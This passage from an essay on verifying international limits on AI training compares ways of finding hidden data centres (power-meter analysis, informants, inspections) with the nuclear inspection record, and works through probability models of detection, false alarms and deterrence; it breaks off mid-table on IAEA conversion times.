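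These results come from simulated data centres, and the estimate of the overhead of disguise comes from a language model with only 30 million parameters. Other machinery with a regular cycle can also set off the alarm. Equipment that smooths a data centre's power use, which grid operators may want anyway, could remove the rhythm before it reaches the meter. The enforcer would then need a second meter closer to the chips.

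Parshall tried a similar approach with the recorded power use of real training jobs on 8 or 16 chips. The jobs' power use repeated a pattern every 10 to 16 seconds, much slower than the patterns Kimpson and colleagues searched for, so a detector for small sites would also have to cover slower patterns. When Parshall added these recordings to real data from campus grids, the detector found them almost every hour in some tests and hardly ever in others, depending on the wiring and how much other activity was on the line.

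For now, false alarms rule out using this method to search a whole country. One false alarm a day on each of America's 200,000 feeders would give investigators six million a month. The Department of Energy warns that continuously sending such detailed readings also creates communication and storage problems for utilities. The method is better suited to data centres the enforcer already knows about. Parshall suggests that the enforcer could combine it with grid records to limit how much computing an operator could hide inside a declared site.

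### People who know

Every hidden site needs people to set it up and keep it running. Parshall estimates that a 16-chip site needs a technician about once a year, so 131 sites would need one or two full-time technicians. Electricians, internet providers and the hosts' own staff might also notice an unusual room full of servers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* also names researchers, air-conditioning engineers and hardware vendors as people who might know about a data centre.

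Whistleblowers can reveal what the machines are for, which can't be learned from photographs or electricity bills. The draft agreement predicts that they will come forward, because states would probably sign such a treaty only if fear of AI were widespread. It suggests that national leaders present reporting hidden chips as a patriotic or humanitarian duty. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* recommends secure channels, including anonymous ones, for reporting secret projects. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to work, because they have strong precedents and can be used to test many kinds of claim.

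Informants are a greater danger to a scattered project than to a concentrated one. Suppose, for illustration, that one person at each of 131 hosts knows about the chips and has a 1% chance of reporting them each year. The chance of at least one report within two years is 93%. If the project uses a single site and ten people know about it, the chance is 18%. A rival that splits up its chips to make random visits less effective therefore increases its exposure to informants. But the 1% could be far lower for carefully chosen staff in a state that punishes disclosure harshly, and they might all stay silent for the same reason.

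Some tips help only a little. Endesa followed up tips from the public with 17,500 inspections and found more than 3,500 cases of fraud, a success rate of 20%, compared with 17% for all its inspections. Somebody who had worked at a hidden site should be a better source than a suspicious neighbour. Even vague information could help, because halving the list of possible sites halves the number of random visits. If an informant knew only that the chips were in a steel mill, for example, inspectors could ignore every other type of host.

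Intelligence agencies can look for people who would never volunteer information. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* compares this with past searches for secret weapons programmes but says AI research is harder to detect, because only the chips and data centres leave much of a physical trace. Agencies could also examine suppliers. Baker and colleagues point out that data centres need many specialised parts besides chips, so a supplier's public statements or private documents might reveal a site its owner never declared.

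### When the rival owns the meters

*How to Catch a GPU* classifies search methods by the access they need. An enforcer can use satellites without permission, but needs access to airspace to fly aircraft and the cooperation of utilities to get electricity records. Parshall's results apply to a country searching its own territory with records it trusts, so they are most useful against a company or criminal group whose government wants to find it.

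Almost every step becomes unreliable against a hostile state. The state could alter the meter readings or leave a customer out of the records. It could order a factory to host the chips, so it wouldn't need to persuade a manager. It would also supply the list of possible hosts. If the list left out a place such as a closed military base, random visits could never find a site there, and N in the formula would count only the places on the list.

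With the state's consent, inspectors could install their own meters on the main lines. The customers' readings would then have to add up to totals that the state couldn't change, which would expose a hidden site that the state had left out of the accounts. But the state could still attribute the site's electricity to an ordinary factory, and inspectors would have to visit the factory to check. The meters would therefore reduce the need for visits, but inspectors would still need a right of entry.

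Sites that generate their own electricity are a problem even domestically, because Parshall's analysis leaves them out. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) describes how xAI built Colossus in a few months with mobile gas turbines and initially ran it without a grid connection. People photographed xAI's turbines, which are easy to spot at that scale. A small generator would be harder to spot, although someone would have to supply its fuel.

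Under an imposed regime, the enforcer has no meters or inspectors inside the rival's territory. Open research has shown satellite images to be reliable for finding sites that draw 10 MW, but a site with 2,048 chips draws only a third of that. By Parshall's estimate, such a site could still complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in two years. Inspectors with unfalsified records and a right of entry would have a 95% chance of finding it if they made 329 visits a year. Without such inspections, the enforcer may never find the site unless someone who knows about it reveals it.

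## What inspectors may see, and the nuclear record

An enforcer's chance of finding a hidden site often depends on which buildings its inspectors may enter, how soon, and what they may look at inside. States have bargained over such rights in nuclear arms control for more than sixty years, and the results are the best evidence of how useful each right is. The main inspectorate is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states without nuclear weapons keep their promise under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire any.

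### Four levels of access

With national technical means alone, an enforcer can see whatever is large, distinctive and slow to build. SALT I, the first US–Soviet agreement to limit strategic missiles, relied on them entirely. The Soviet Union rejected inspections for fear of espionage (Baker 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). Remote sensors can also work very well when a violation sends a signal a long way. A network of about 300 stations detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests. Training an AI model sends out no comparable signal. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) concludes that satellites and spying can reveal the broad shape of a rival's investment in chips and power, but can't reliably show whether it is using its computers within the rules.

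Visits to declared sites add a check on correctness. Under the IAEA's standard arrangement, a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a state lists its nuclear material and where it is. Inspectors then count, weigh and sample it, install cameras, and come back every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material. They need to measure only a sample precisely. If an operator has taken a little plutonium from 50 of the 1,000 containers in a store, inspectors who pick 58 at random have a 95% chance of including at least one of the 50. The IAEA aims for a detection probability of 90% to 95% for the most sensitive material. Baker knows of no state that has tried in about 50 years to divert enough material for a bomb from a facility under these safeguards, though several have built secret facilities elsewhere.

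Challenge inspections can reach those other places. The Additional Protocol, an extra agreement the IAEA introduced in the 1990s, lets inspectors visit a wide range of nuclear-related sites at 24 hours' notice and request environmental samples from any location in the country. But inspectors still need to know where to go, and Baker finds that tips from national intelligence agencies appear irreplaceable. The agencies also need the inspectors, because other governments have little reason to trust an accusation based on secret methods. For AI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would use challenge inspections as one way to find chips. Once the chips are in monitored facilities, inspectors would initially have continuous physical access to them.

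Inspectors can investigate the past through interviews and records. They can compare years of operating logs with the material in storage, or ask an engineer where a delivery went. Engineers are more likely to answer honestly if no government official is in the room and they can leave the country should their answers put them in danger. Some of the most valuable informants come forward for reasons no inspectorate could plan around. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) describes how Iraq concealed most of its biological weapons programme for years after the 1991 Gulf War. The United States learned about it only when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family dispute.

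### Delay, managed access and refusal

A state that has granted these rights can still make them less useful. Some delay is unavoidable, because the officials who escort inspectors may lack clearance to enter a building. Other delays come from the rules. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is not yet in force, at least 30 of the 51 members of an executive council would have to vote for a challenge inspection.

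Delay would probably harm AI inspections more than nuclear ones. Uranium particles can remain in a building after the equipment has gone. The IAEA took samples at three suspected sites in Iran and found man-made uranium particles at all of them, which Iran struggled to explain. Chips leave no comparable residue, so if a crew removed a few racks of servers overnight, inspectors who arrived the next day could find an empty room with an unusually large power supply.

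Managed access means the host lets inspectors in but limits what they can see. US and Russian inspectors counted missile warheads under soft covers that hid their design. Under the Additional Protocol, inspectors at a location with no declared connection to nuclear work must first take environmental samples. They may look around and use other instruments only if the samples don't resolve the question. A state that can't provide access must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors by other means, for example at a neighbouring location. On a military base, a host could similarly cover its screens and documents while inspectors checked each room for racks of AI chips.

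A refusal to admit inspectors is stronger evidence of a covert project when an innocent state would be less likely to refuse. Suppose the enforcer thinks there is a 10% chance that a building contains a covert project, and that a guilty state would refuse entry 90% of the time. If an innocent state would refuse only 10% of the time, a refusal raises the chance of a covert project to 50%. But if the building contains military secrets, and an innocent state would therefore refuse 60% of the time, a refusal raises that chance to only 14%.

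An enforcer can make refusals more informative by penalizing them. The IAEA can report a state to the UN Security Council merely because it can't verify that the state is complying, so an innocent state has a strong reason to let inspectors in. Baker notes that in practice the agency seems to report states only when it has fairly clear evidence of a serious violation.

### Who found the secret nuclear programmes

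The table shows what five states hid and how it was discovered. All five had comprehensive safeguards agreements, which gave inspectors little power to search beyond declared sites.

| Case | What the state hid | How long | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | A programme to build nuclear weapons | Most of the 1980s, until 1991 | Iraq lost the Gulf War |
| South Africa | A past programme that had built seven nuclear devices | Until March 1993, including 16 months of inspections | The president announced it |
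| North Korea | Plutonium production and two suspected waste stores | Until 1992, within months of the first inspections | IAEA samples and American satellite images |
| Iran, Natanz | A large uranium enrichment plant | About two years of construction, until August 2002 | An exiled opposition group announced it |
| Iran, Fordow | An enrichment plant inside a mountain | About three years, until September 2009 | Western intelligence agencies found it |
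| Syria | A nuclear reactor | About six years, until September 2007 | Israeli intelligence found it and Israel bombed it |

Iraq did some of its secret work in buildings next to the ones inspectors visited. The inspectors had little authority to look inside those neighboring buildings, and Baker lists the reasons experts give for this. Negotiators had assumed that intelligence agencies would find and report secret plants, an assumption that failed badly in Iraq. They also thought that most states couldn't master the whole process of making bomb material, that states would never accept wider access, and that the IAEA had no good way to search.

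After 1991 the IAEA began to use powers it already had, such as environmental sampling, and negotiated the Additional Protocol. But each state has to accept the protocol separately, and many have not. Allison and Herzog (2025) observe in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that detection has tended to improve in jumps after crises, while the technology that helps proliferators improves continuously. This pattern is worrying for AI because an enforcer that missed one dangerous project might not get the chance to write better rules.

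South Africa is the best example of a state showing that it had left nothing out of its nuclear declaration. Its safeguards agreement took effect in September 1991, and four days later the IAEA's member states asked the agency to verify that the declaration was complete. *Nuclear verification in South Africa* (Von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, 1995), written by three current or former officials of the agency's safeguards department, describes the work. Inspectors arrived that November and spent months comparing operating records with accounts and analysing the material itself. South Africa let them into closed plants and gave them old operating records. The records and access let them estimate how much bomb material the plants had ever made and compare it with what was left, much as an enforcer might compare a chip factory's output with the chips in data centres.

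In March 1993 President de Klerk revealed that South Africa had built seven nuclear devices and later destroyed them. Von Baeckmann and colleagues report that the IAEA then added nuclear weapons experts to its team and began to investigate the former weapons programme. The Belfer Center at Harvard recounts that years later the IAEA concluded for the first time that all of South Africa's nuclear material was in peaceful use. An IAEA bulletin concludes that inspectors can't effectively check whether a state has declared everything without "a high level of co-operation with the State". This suggests that inspections would work better under an agreement between willing parties than under an imposed regime.

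North Korea shows how visits to declared sites can expose an incomplete declaration. It submitted its first report on 4 May 1992, and inspections began that month. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, analysis of its plutonium and nuclear waste suggested that it had undeclared plutonium. Meanwhile, the United States gave the agency satellite images of two unlisted structures of a type that normally holds nuclear waste. North Korea had hidden them with trees and other camouflage, according to a history on a United Nations website.

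The IAEA had found the discrepancy, but its inspectors still couldn't get into the buildings. Its director general, Hans Blix, asked for another visit and for samples, and North Korean officials replied that taking samples wouldn't be "normal". North Korea then refused access, saying the sites were military. In February 1993 Blix formally demanded a special inspection, the strongest right the safeguards agreement provides, and North Korea rejected that too. On 1 April the agency's board found it in breach of the agreement. North Korea later left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons. Thirty years after the first inspections, the IAEA (2022) reported that it still couldn't verify that North Korea's declarations were correct and complete.

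Iran and Syria fit the same pattern, except that the first evidence came from outside the inspectorate. Under the rules Iran followed in 2002, it didn't have to report Natanz until six months before bringing in nuclear material, so a plant could legally stay secret until then. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2006, and declared Fordow to the IAEA only days before Western leaders revealed it in 2009. In Syria, inspectors visited the bombed site once, and the agency didn't conclude until 2011 that the building had "very likely" been a reactor.

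Inspectors found important evidence before anyone else announced it in only one of the six cases, and even then they had help from American satellites. The nuclear record therefore supports the objection that enforcement needs a nearly perfect search, at least when inspectors can't go beyond declared sites. But it doesn't show that a violator needs only one success. In Iraq, Syria and South Africa, the secret programmes ended in war, bombing or voluntary disarmament, and none of the three states has nuclear weapons today.

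### A favourable record with missing entries

Baker is more optimistic about the record as a whole. No non-nuclear state has acquired nuclear weapons while it was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, although by one count seven pursued them. The strongest widely used system in each of three areas (stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, limiting US and Russian arsenals, and banning tests) has had no known major failure. Weaker systems did fail, and states then replaced them with stronger ones.

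This is good evidence that wider access helps, but the strongest systems have had few tests. Baker finds almost no known cases of states pursuing nuclear weapons under the Additional Protocol, apart from Iran. A system that had detected three attempts out of three could still plausibly miss up to 63% of attempts, because a system with that miss rate would catch three in a row 5% of the time. The lack of attempts may mean that the system deters cheating, or that the states most likely to cheat refuse to join.

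A larger problem is that the record leaves out cheating that was never detected. Suppose ten states cheated and five were never found out. The public would know of five attempts and five detections, and the system would look perfect. The IAEA itself is often unsure. In 2021, 132 states had both kinds of agreement, and the agency was still evaluating 60 of them for undeclared nuclear material or activities.

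Baker gives two reasons to think there are few undiscovered nuclear programmes. States want nuclear weapons partly for deterrence and prestige, which usually require other states to know about them. New leaders or new incentives have led governments to reveal old programmes, as in South Africa and Libya. Neither reason applies as well to AI. A government with a secret AI system might benefit most by using it quietly for research or hacking. If the system were powerful enough, disclosure ten years later would come too late to matter.

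Baker considers rules on training AI with large numbers of specialised chips and concludes that the main foreseeable obstacles could become no worse than those that states managed in nuclear arms control. That would require preparing secure ways to check chips without exposing private data, and an initial monitoring system that states could quickly expand. Cost seems a smaller obstacle, since the IAEA spent only about $150 million on verification in 2022. But Baker's comparison is mostly about chips that inspectors can reach, so it is much less reassuring about undeclared data centres.

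### Why an innocent state might refuse

Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because the access that proves compliance can also expose a state's weaknesses. In their model, one state may secretly arm and another monitors it. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, monitoring deters the first state from cheating if:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

τ is the chance that monitoring detects an attempt to arm in a given period, and λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds in that period. G is how much better off the arming state is if it succeeds than if it is caught and punished, and k is the cost of trying. S is the surplus from keeping the agreement, which the monitoring state can use as a reward. The left side is the reward the arming state can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

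Suppose, in invented units, that λ is 10%, S is 20, k is 1 and G is 40. Monitoring then has to detect at least 6% of attempts in each period. If G doubles to 80, it has to detect 28%. But each increase in τ may reveal more about the state's defences, and above some level the other side would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the agreement. If that level is 20%, an agreement is possible in the first example but not in the second. AI could raise the level of detection required, because a decisive system would make G very large. It could also make inspections more revealing, because the data centres that inspectors need to see may also be used for military work.

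Coe and Vaynman show that without this trade-off, some level of monitoring would always make an agreement possible, however tempting it was to cheat. This is a useful reply to the claim that verification is too hard. In their account, states could nearly always make cheating visible by giving inspectors enough access, and the obstacle is what else the inspectors would learn.

Iraq in the 1990s is their clearest example. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but they were also where he lived. The security service that had concealed the weapons programmes also protected him. The United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved sites like these. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq still had forbidden weapons, and this error contributed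 to the 2003 war.

Democracies have refused access for similar reasons. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of its armed forces because inspectors would have seen how few supplies it had, and France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union rejected the proposal, and American officials eventually realised they couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on those terms either.

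### Technology that is everywhere

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 military technologies on two measures. The first is how easily an observer can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. The second is how widely armies and the civilian economy use it, which determines how many unrelated secrets inspectors might see.

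| | Few uses, kept apart from other work | Many uses throughout the armed forces or economy |
|---|---|---|
| Military use is easy to recognise | Long-range missiles from the 1970s: the technology creates few obstacles | Warships and aircraft: states rely on spying or restricted visits |
| Military use is hard to recognise | Nuclear material: states accept intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and modern satellites: almost no agreements |

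Nuclear material fuels both bombs and power stations, so inspectors have to examine it closely. But inspecting a nuclear plant reveals little about a country's tanks, aircraft or other industries. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from West German reactors, but they didn't mention any wider military risk. They also saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany wasn't building a bomb, since Moscow would then have less reason to attack.

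Satellites became harder to control as they became more useful. In 1978 the United States and the Soviet Union began talks on banning anti-satellite weapons. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, since a spacecraft that can repair a satellite can also sabotage one. Inspections might have settled such questions, but in 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could create an unacceptable risk of disclosing sensitive information.

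AI chips seem closer to satellites than to uranium on both counts. The same cluster can train a forbidden model, answer customers' questions and analyse intelligence. Daley places large AI clusters between missile silos and biotechnology, because they are big, power-hungry installations but their uses are hard to separate. Inspectors could recognise a cluster of 100,000 chips by its size, without looking at any files, and that would be enough to enforce a ban on undeclared clusters. They would have to look much more closely to enforce a rule about what declared chips may compute.

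### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, and they disagreed about how many on-site inspections to allow. Seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Kennedy wanted seven. In a letter to Khrushchev that April, printed in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State* (1963), Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, pointed out that the Western demand had already come down from about twenty. They suggested a quota covering several years, which they could draw on more flexibly. *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, a press report in Papers Past, put the figure at 30 inspections over seven years.

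The dispute was partly a misunderstanding. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, an official history, recounts that Khrushchev believed an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had offered two to four inspections. Dean insisted he had said eight to ten. No interpreter had been present. But Khrushchev had also long maintained that more than three would amount to spying, and in July he withdrew his offer to allow even that many. The treaty the two countries signed in August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. Leaving out underground tests removed the need for inspections, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains.

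How much the difference between three and seven visits mattered depended on what else the inspectors knew. Suppose there were 40 suspicious tremors in a year and one was a secret test. If inspectors chose at random, three visits would have a 7.5% chance of including it, and seven would have 17.5%. If other intelligence narrowed the list to ten, the chances would be 30% and 70%. Each government's number was a political judgement about how much uncertainty to accept. Daley says that neither came from a technical expert.

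The number also meant little until the two sides agreed on what an inspection would involve. Khrushchev wanted to fix the quota first and thought the rest would be easy, while Kennedy and Macmillan wanted to settle the procedures first. An AI agreement that promised twenty challenge inspections a year would face the same problem. Twenty visits with 24 hours' notice and a right to open every door could be more useful than a hundred with a week's notice and a fixed route.

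### Checks that reveal less

The most promising reply is that an inspector doesn't need to see everything to learn whether a state is complying. The ban on intermediate-range missiles shows this can work. By 1987 the United States had given up on searching anywhere at any time and instead proposed continuous monitoring at a single Soviet missile factory, with a sensor that could tell whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Coe and Vaynman report that both sides knew this would leave some violations undetected. Soviet leaders had also concluded that their generals objected to inspection more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military strength. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that domestic changes, such as a new leader, can make rivals willing to risk an agreement with intensive verification.

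Harack and colleagues propose something similar for AI. States would install simple, single-purpose devices in data centres to record what the chips do. They would also build a data centre that both sides had checked, to run computations that reveal an agreed answer but not the data behind it. Inspectors might learn, for example, that a training run stayed below the limit without seeing the model or the code. Harack and colleagues judge that states couldn't verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort.

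So far researchers have shown much less than that. Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced information leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but says it doesn't establish that a whole monitoring regime could protect secrets from a hostile state. Under Daley's own requirement, "filterability", monitoring should separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected state check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Daley calls it "conjecture" whether anyone can achieve this for large AI clusters.

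Better monitoring can make agreement harder. Daley describes a loop that begins when a state that fears spying restricts the data it provides, which leaves the other side less certain that the state is complying. The other side then uses better analysis to extract more from the data it has. But the same analysis can reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computing supply is, especially when combined with satellite images and hiring records. The inspected state must also worry about what future AI systems could infer from data it hands over today. It therefore restricts access further, and domestic opponents of the agreement cite the remaining uncertainty to demand stricter checks.

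Daley hopes only to slow this loop. Rival governments and independent scientists would test monitoring systems together before negotiating, to establish what each system detects, what information it leaks and how quickly it gives warning. Scientists set a precedent when they spent two decades developing methods that later became part of the nuclear test-ban treaty's verification system, but AI negotiators would need results much sooner.

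Like other devices installed in known data centres, privacy-preserving monitors can't reveal chips that inspectors haven't found. Harack and colleagues suggest also letting states hide the exact locations of declared chips, to protect them from attack. This might persuade armed forces to accept monitoring, but it could also help a state cheat. If a satellite found an unlisted data centre, the host could claim that its chips were already monitored and its location was a legitimate secret. Inspectors would need some way to test that claim without visiting every protected site.

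## How much error an enforcer can accept

If inspectors search a country and find nothing, a covert project there is less likely but still possible. How much less likely depends on r, the probability before the search that a covert project exists, and on the detection probability d, the chance that the search would find a project if there were one.

Leaving false alarms aside, the search finds a project with probability rd and misses one with probability r(1 − d), and with probability 1 − r there is nothing to find. If the search comes back empty, the remaining possibilities add up to 1 − rd. The chance that a project exists is then:

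r(1 − d) ÷ (1 − rd)

Suppose 20 of 100 rivals have a covert project. A search that has a 50% chance of detecting each project exposes ten of them. Ten of the remaining 90 rivals are still hiding one, so a rival whose search finds nothing has an 11% chance of having a project. A search with a 95% chance of detection exposes 19 projects and leaves one among the remaining 81 rivals, which lowers that chance to 1.2%.

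### When officials start from different suspicions

Those figures assume that everyone agrees on the 20%. The table shows what happens if they don't.

| Chance of a project before the search | After an empty search, d = 50% | After an empty search, d = 95% | After an empty search, d = 99% | d needed to bring the chance down to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.6% | 0.3% | 0.05% | 81% |
| 20% | 11% | 1.2% | 0.2% | 96% |
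| 60% | 43% | 7% | 1.5% | 99.3% |
| 90% | 82% | 31% | 8% | 99.9% |

Two officials can agree that a search had a 95% chance of finding a secret project and still draw opposite conclusions when it finds nothing. An official who put the chance that a project existed at 5% before the search can stop worrying, while one who put it at 90% still sees nearly a one-in-three chance.

Nobody can look up the right starting figure. *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (Woolf, 2011), a report for the US Congress, describes how much it can change with the political climate. During the 1970s and 1980s, many Americans assumed that the Soviet Union would cheat if it could, and imagined elaborate ways for it to hide extra missiles. In 2002, the US defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, told the Senate that a new treaty with Russia needed no detailed verification measures because neither side had any interest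 in evading it.

For AI, the starting figure is even harder to estimate. Allison and Herzog warn that AI is developing so quickly and unpredictably that analysts lack the data to assign confident probabilities to secret nuclear programmes. A covert AI project adds a second unknown, because a government's temptation to run one depends on how decisive it expects advanced AI to be, and experts disagree about how decisive it will be.

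The chance that a rival is cheating, before any search, also depends on how good the search is. Allison and Herzog describe states choosing between "hedging", in which they build up legal capabilities and wait, and "hiding", which becomes more attractive when detection is weak. A stronger search therefore reassures the enforcer both by deterring cheating and by making an empty result better evidence that there is no project. If a rival facing a 50% detection probability has a 40% chance of cheating, there is still a 25% chance of a hidden project after a search finds nothing. If raising detection to 95% also cuts the chance of cheating to 5%, that figure falls to 0.3%.

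### Iraq, 2002–03

UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 after four years away. By the following March they had carried out more than 700 inspections at about 400 sites. They found missiles that exceeded the permitted range and a few empty chemical warheads, but no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and no sign of a revived nuclear programme. Hans Blix, who now led the search for everything except nuclear weapons, said the remaining work would take months. The United States and its allies invaded on 20 March. Their own investigators later concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons in 1991.

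Rumsfeld had argued that the absence of evidence isn't evidence of absence. Strictly speaking this is wrong, because an empty search lowers the probability whenever it had some chance of succeeding. But it may not lower it by much. Suppose the inspections had a 50% chance of finding any weapons that existed. An official who was 90% sure of the weapons beforehand would still have been 82% sure afterwards, while one who began at 30% would have dropped to 18%. (These numbers are invented, since neither camp published any.)

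More inspections could have persuaded only officials who believed that inspectors could find the weapons. Anyone who thought Iraq could hide everything was in effect setting d at zero, so no number of visits could change their mind. The sceptics had some reason for doubt, because Iraq had hidden a nuclear weapons programme from inspectors in the 1980s.

American officials also wanted Iraq to prove that it had disarmed. It couldn't, partly because it had destroyed many weapons in secret without keeping adequate records. Blix warned the Security Council against concluding that weapons existed just because nobody could account for them. The war and the violence that followed killed well over 100,000 people. A government that had scrapped 50,000 AI chips without witnesses would also be unable to prove it, and a rival demanding certainty could treat the gap in its records as evidence of a hidden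 data centre.

### Innocent suspects

An enforcer that lowers its standard of evidence to avoid missing anything will suspect more innocent people. Suppose 20 covert sites are hidden among the 943,000 American commercial buildings that, by Parshall's count, use more than 25 kW on average. Suppose also that a test flags 95% of the covert sites and only 1% of the other buildings. It would flag 19 covert sites and about 9,400 other buildings, so a flagged building would have only a 0.2% chance of being a covert site.

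A second test with the same error rates, applied only to the flagged buildings, would leave 18 covert sites and 94 innocent ones. A third would leave 17 covert sites and about one innocent building. But each test misses a covert site, and the calculation assumes that the tests' errors are independent. A factory with electricity records like a data centre's may well have similar heat readings too.

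Whether 9,400 false alarms matter depends on what the enforcer does about them. At the rate of American workplace safety inspections, inspectors could visit every flagged building in four months. An enforcer that can't send inspectors must rely on intelligence, economic pressure or force, and it can't bomb 9,400 buildings to stop 19 projects.

How much evidence an enforcer needs before using force depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Let H be the harm from leaving a real project alone and C the harm from attacking an innocent site. Attacking does less expected harm than waiting once the probability that the site hides a real project exceeds C ÷ (C + H). If missing a project would be nine times as harmful as attacking an innocent site, the enforcer should attack when that probability is above 10%. If it would be 99 times as harmful, the threshold falls to 1%, and up to 99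 of every 100 sites attacked could be innocent.

This reasoning makes extreme fear of AI dangerous in itself. It also assumes that C is modest, which isn't true if the innocent site belongs to a nuclear-armed state that might retaliate. Inspections are valuable because they let an enforcer follow up a weak suspicion without either ignoring it or starting a war.

### How likely discovery must be to deter

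An enforcer doesn't have to find every project if the risk of discovery persuades rivals not to start one. *Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001) describes deterrence as the generally accepted primary aim of verification. Mathematicians have studied the problem since the early 1960s, when the US government commissioned work on inspection games, which model an inspector and somebody who may break the rules.

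*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) begins with ticket inspectors on Munich's public transport. If a ticket costs €3 and the fine is €60, a passenger who cares only about money will buy a ticket whenever the chance of a check is above 5%. The inspectors can therefore leave most passengers unchecked.

The version for arms control gives a state nothing for complying, a gain G for cheating undetected, and a penalty P if inspectors catch it. With detection probability d, cheating is worth (1 − d)G − dP on average. That is negative, and so cheating doesn't pay, when:

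d > G ÷ (G + P)

| Gain compared with penalty | Detection probability needed to deter |
|---|---|
| One ninth as large | 10% |
| Equal | 50% |
| 9 times as large | 90% |
| 99 times as large | 99% |

This condition is slightly easier to meet than the one Cankaya takes from cryptography, because Avenhaus assumes that a cheater who is caught loses the gain from cheating.

False alarms weaken deterrence because a state that can be harmed by a false accusation has less reason to be honest. In Avenhaus's model, the probability of detection must then exceed (G + αF) ÷ (G + P), where α is the probability of a false alarm and F is the harm it does to the accused state. If G and P are equal, F is half as large as either, and α is 20%, the required probability rises from 50% to 55%. At the 1% false-alarm rate common in nuclear accounting, it barely rises.

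The inspector's own incentives are another problem. An inspector that expects the state to comply would rather not inspect, because inspecting could only produce false alarms. But if it stops inspecting, the state will cheat. In Avenhaus's solution, the inspector publicly commits to inspecting every time and announces how sensitive its test will be. A more sensitive test misses fewer violations but raises more false alarms, so the inspector should choose the lowest false-alarm rate at which the state no longer gains by cheating. That rate is above zero, because in the model a test that never raises a false alarm also never detects cheating.

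The penalty deters only if the rival expects to suffer it. Woolf recalls that many American analysts in the 1970s and 1980s opposed arms treaties because they thought the United States would lack the forces or political will to respond even if it caught the Soviet Union cheating. If a penalty follows only half of all discoveries, its deterrent value is halved, and with gain and penalty equal, the detection probability needed rises from 50% to 67%.

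### Rivals that no penalty deters

Prevention is harder than deterrence because the enforcer must also catch a rival that would cheat regardless of the penalty. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the rival weighs the risks and sees the gain from cheating and the penalty as equally large, and a 10% chance that no penalty would stop it.

- At a detection probability of 40%, the rival cheats whichever kind it is, and there is a 60% chance that it has a project nobody finds.
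- At 60%, only the undeterrable rival cheats, and the chance falls to 4%.
- At 95%, it falls to 0.5%.

Most of the improvement comes from passing the 50% needed for deterrence, which a far from perfect search can do. Reducing the remaining few per cent requires much better detection, probably even better than the figures suggest, because a state that cheats despite a high risk of discovery is likely to have prepared carefully. A search that finds 95% of ordinary violators may find a much smaller share of such states.

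The hardest rival to deter is one that expects AI to put it beyond punishment, because only the risk of being discovered before it succeeds can deter it. As G grows without limit, G ÷ (G + P) approaches 100%, so deterrence would require the near-perfect search described in the objection.

But a secret project might fail even if nobody finds it. Suppose success would be worth 99 times the penalty, and the rival thinks an undetected project has a 10% chance of succeeding. Its expected gain if undetected is then 9.9 times the penalty, so a 91% chance of detection is enough to deter it, rather than the 99% needed if success were certain. If the rival sees only a 1% chance of success, a 50% chance of detection is enough. An enforcer can lower the rival's estimate by limiting the number of missing chips, because a rival with less hardware has less reason to expect success.

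The enforcer can also increase the loss from discovery. If a member of an agreement receives chips, trade or security guarantees that it would lose if caught cheating, these count as part of the penalty. When the gain from cheating is 99 units and the penalty is one, adding benefits worth 50 units lowers the detection probability needed for deterrence from 99% to 66%.

Fear can lead a rival to cheat as much as ambition can. Baker points out that weak verification makes it less likely that anyone will stop a state from cheating, and also gives that state a reason to cheat before the other side does. A government that believes its competitor has a hidden project would be cheating partly to avoid defeat. An enforcer would weaken that motive by opening its own data centres to inspection. If it exempted itself, its rivals would be harder to deter.

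### What nuclear inspectors settle for

The IAEA doesn't aim for certainty. Its safeguards glossary defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of nuclear material from which it can't rule out someone making a bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235. The IAEA also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into bomb components.

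| Starting material | Estimated conversion time |
|---|---|
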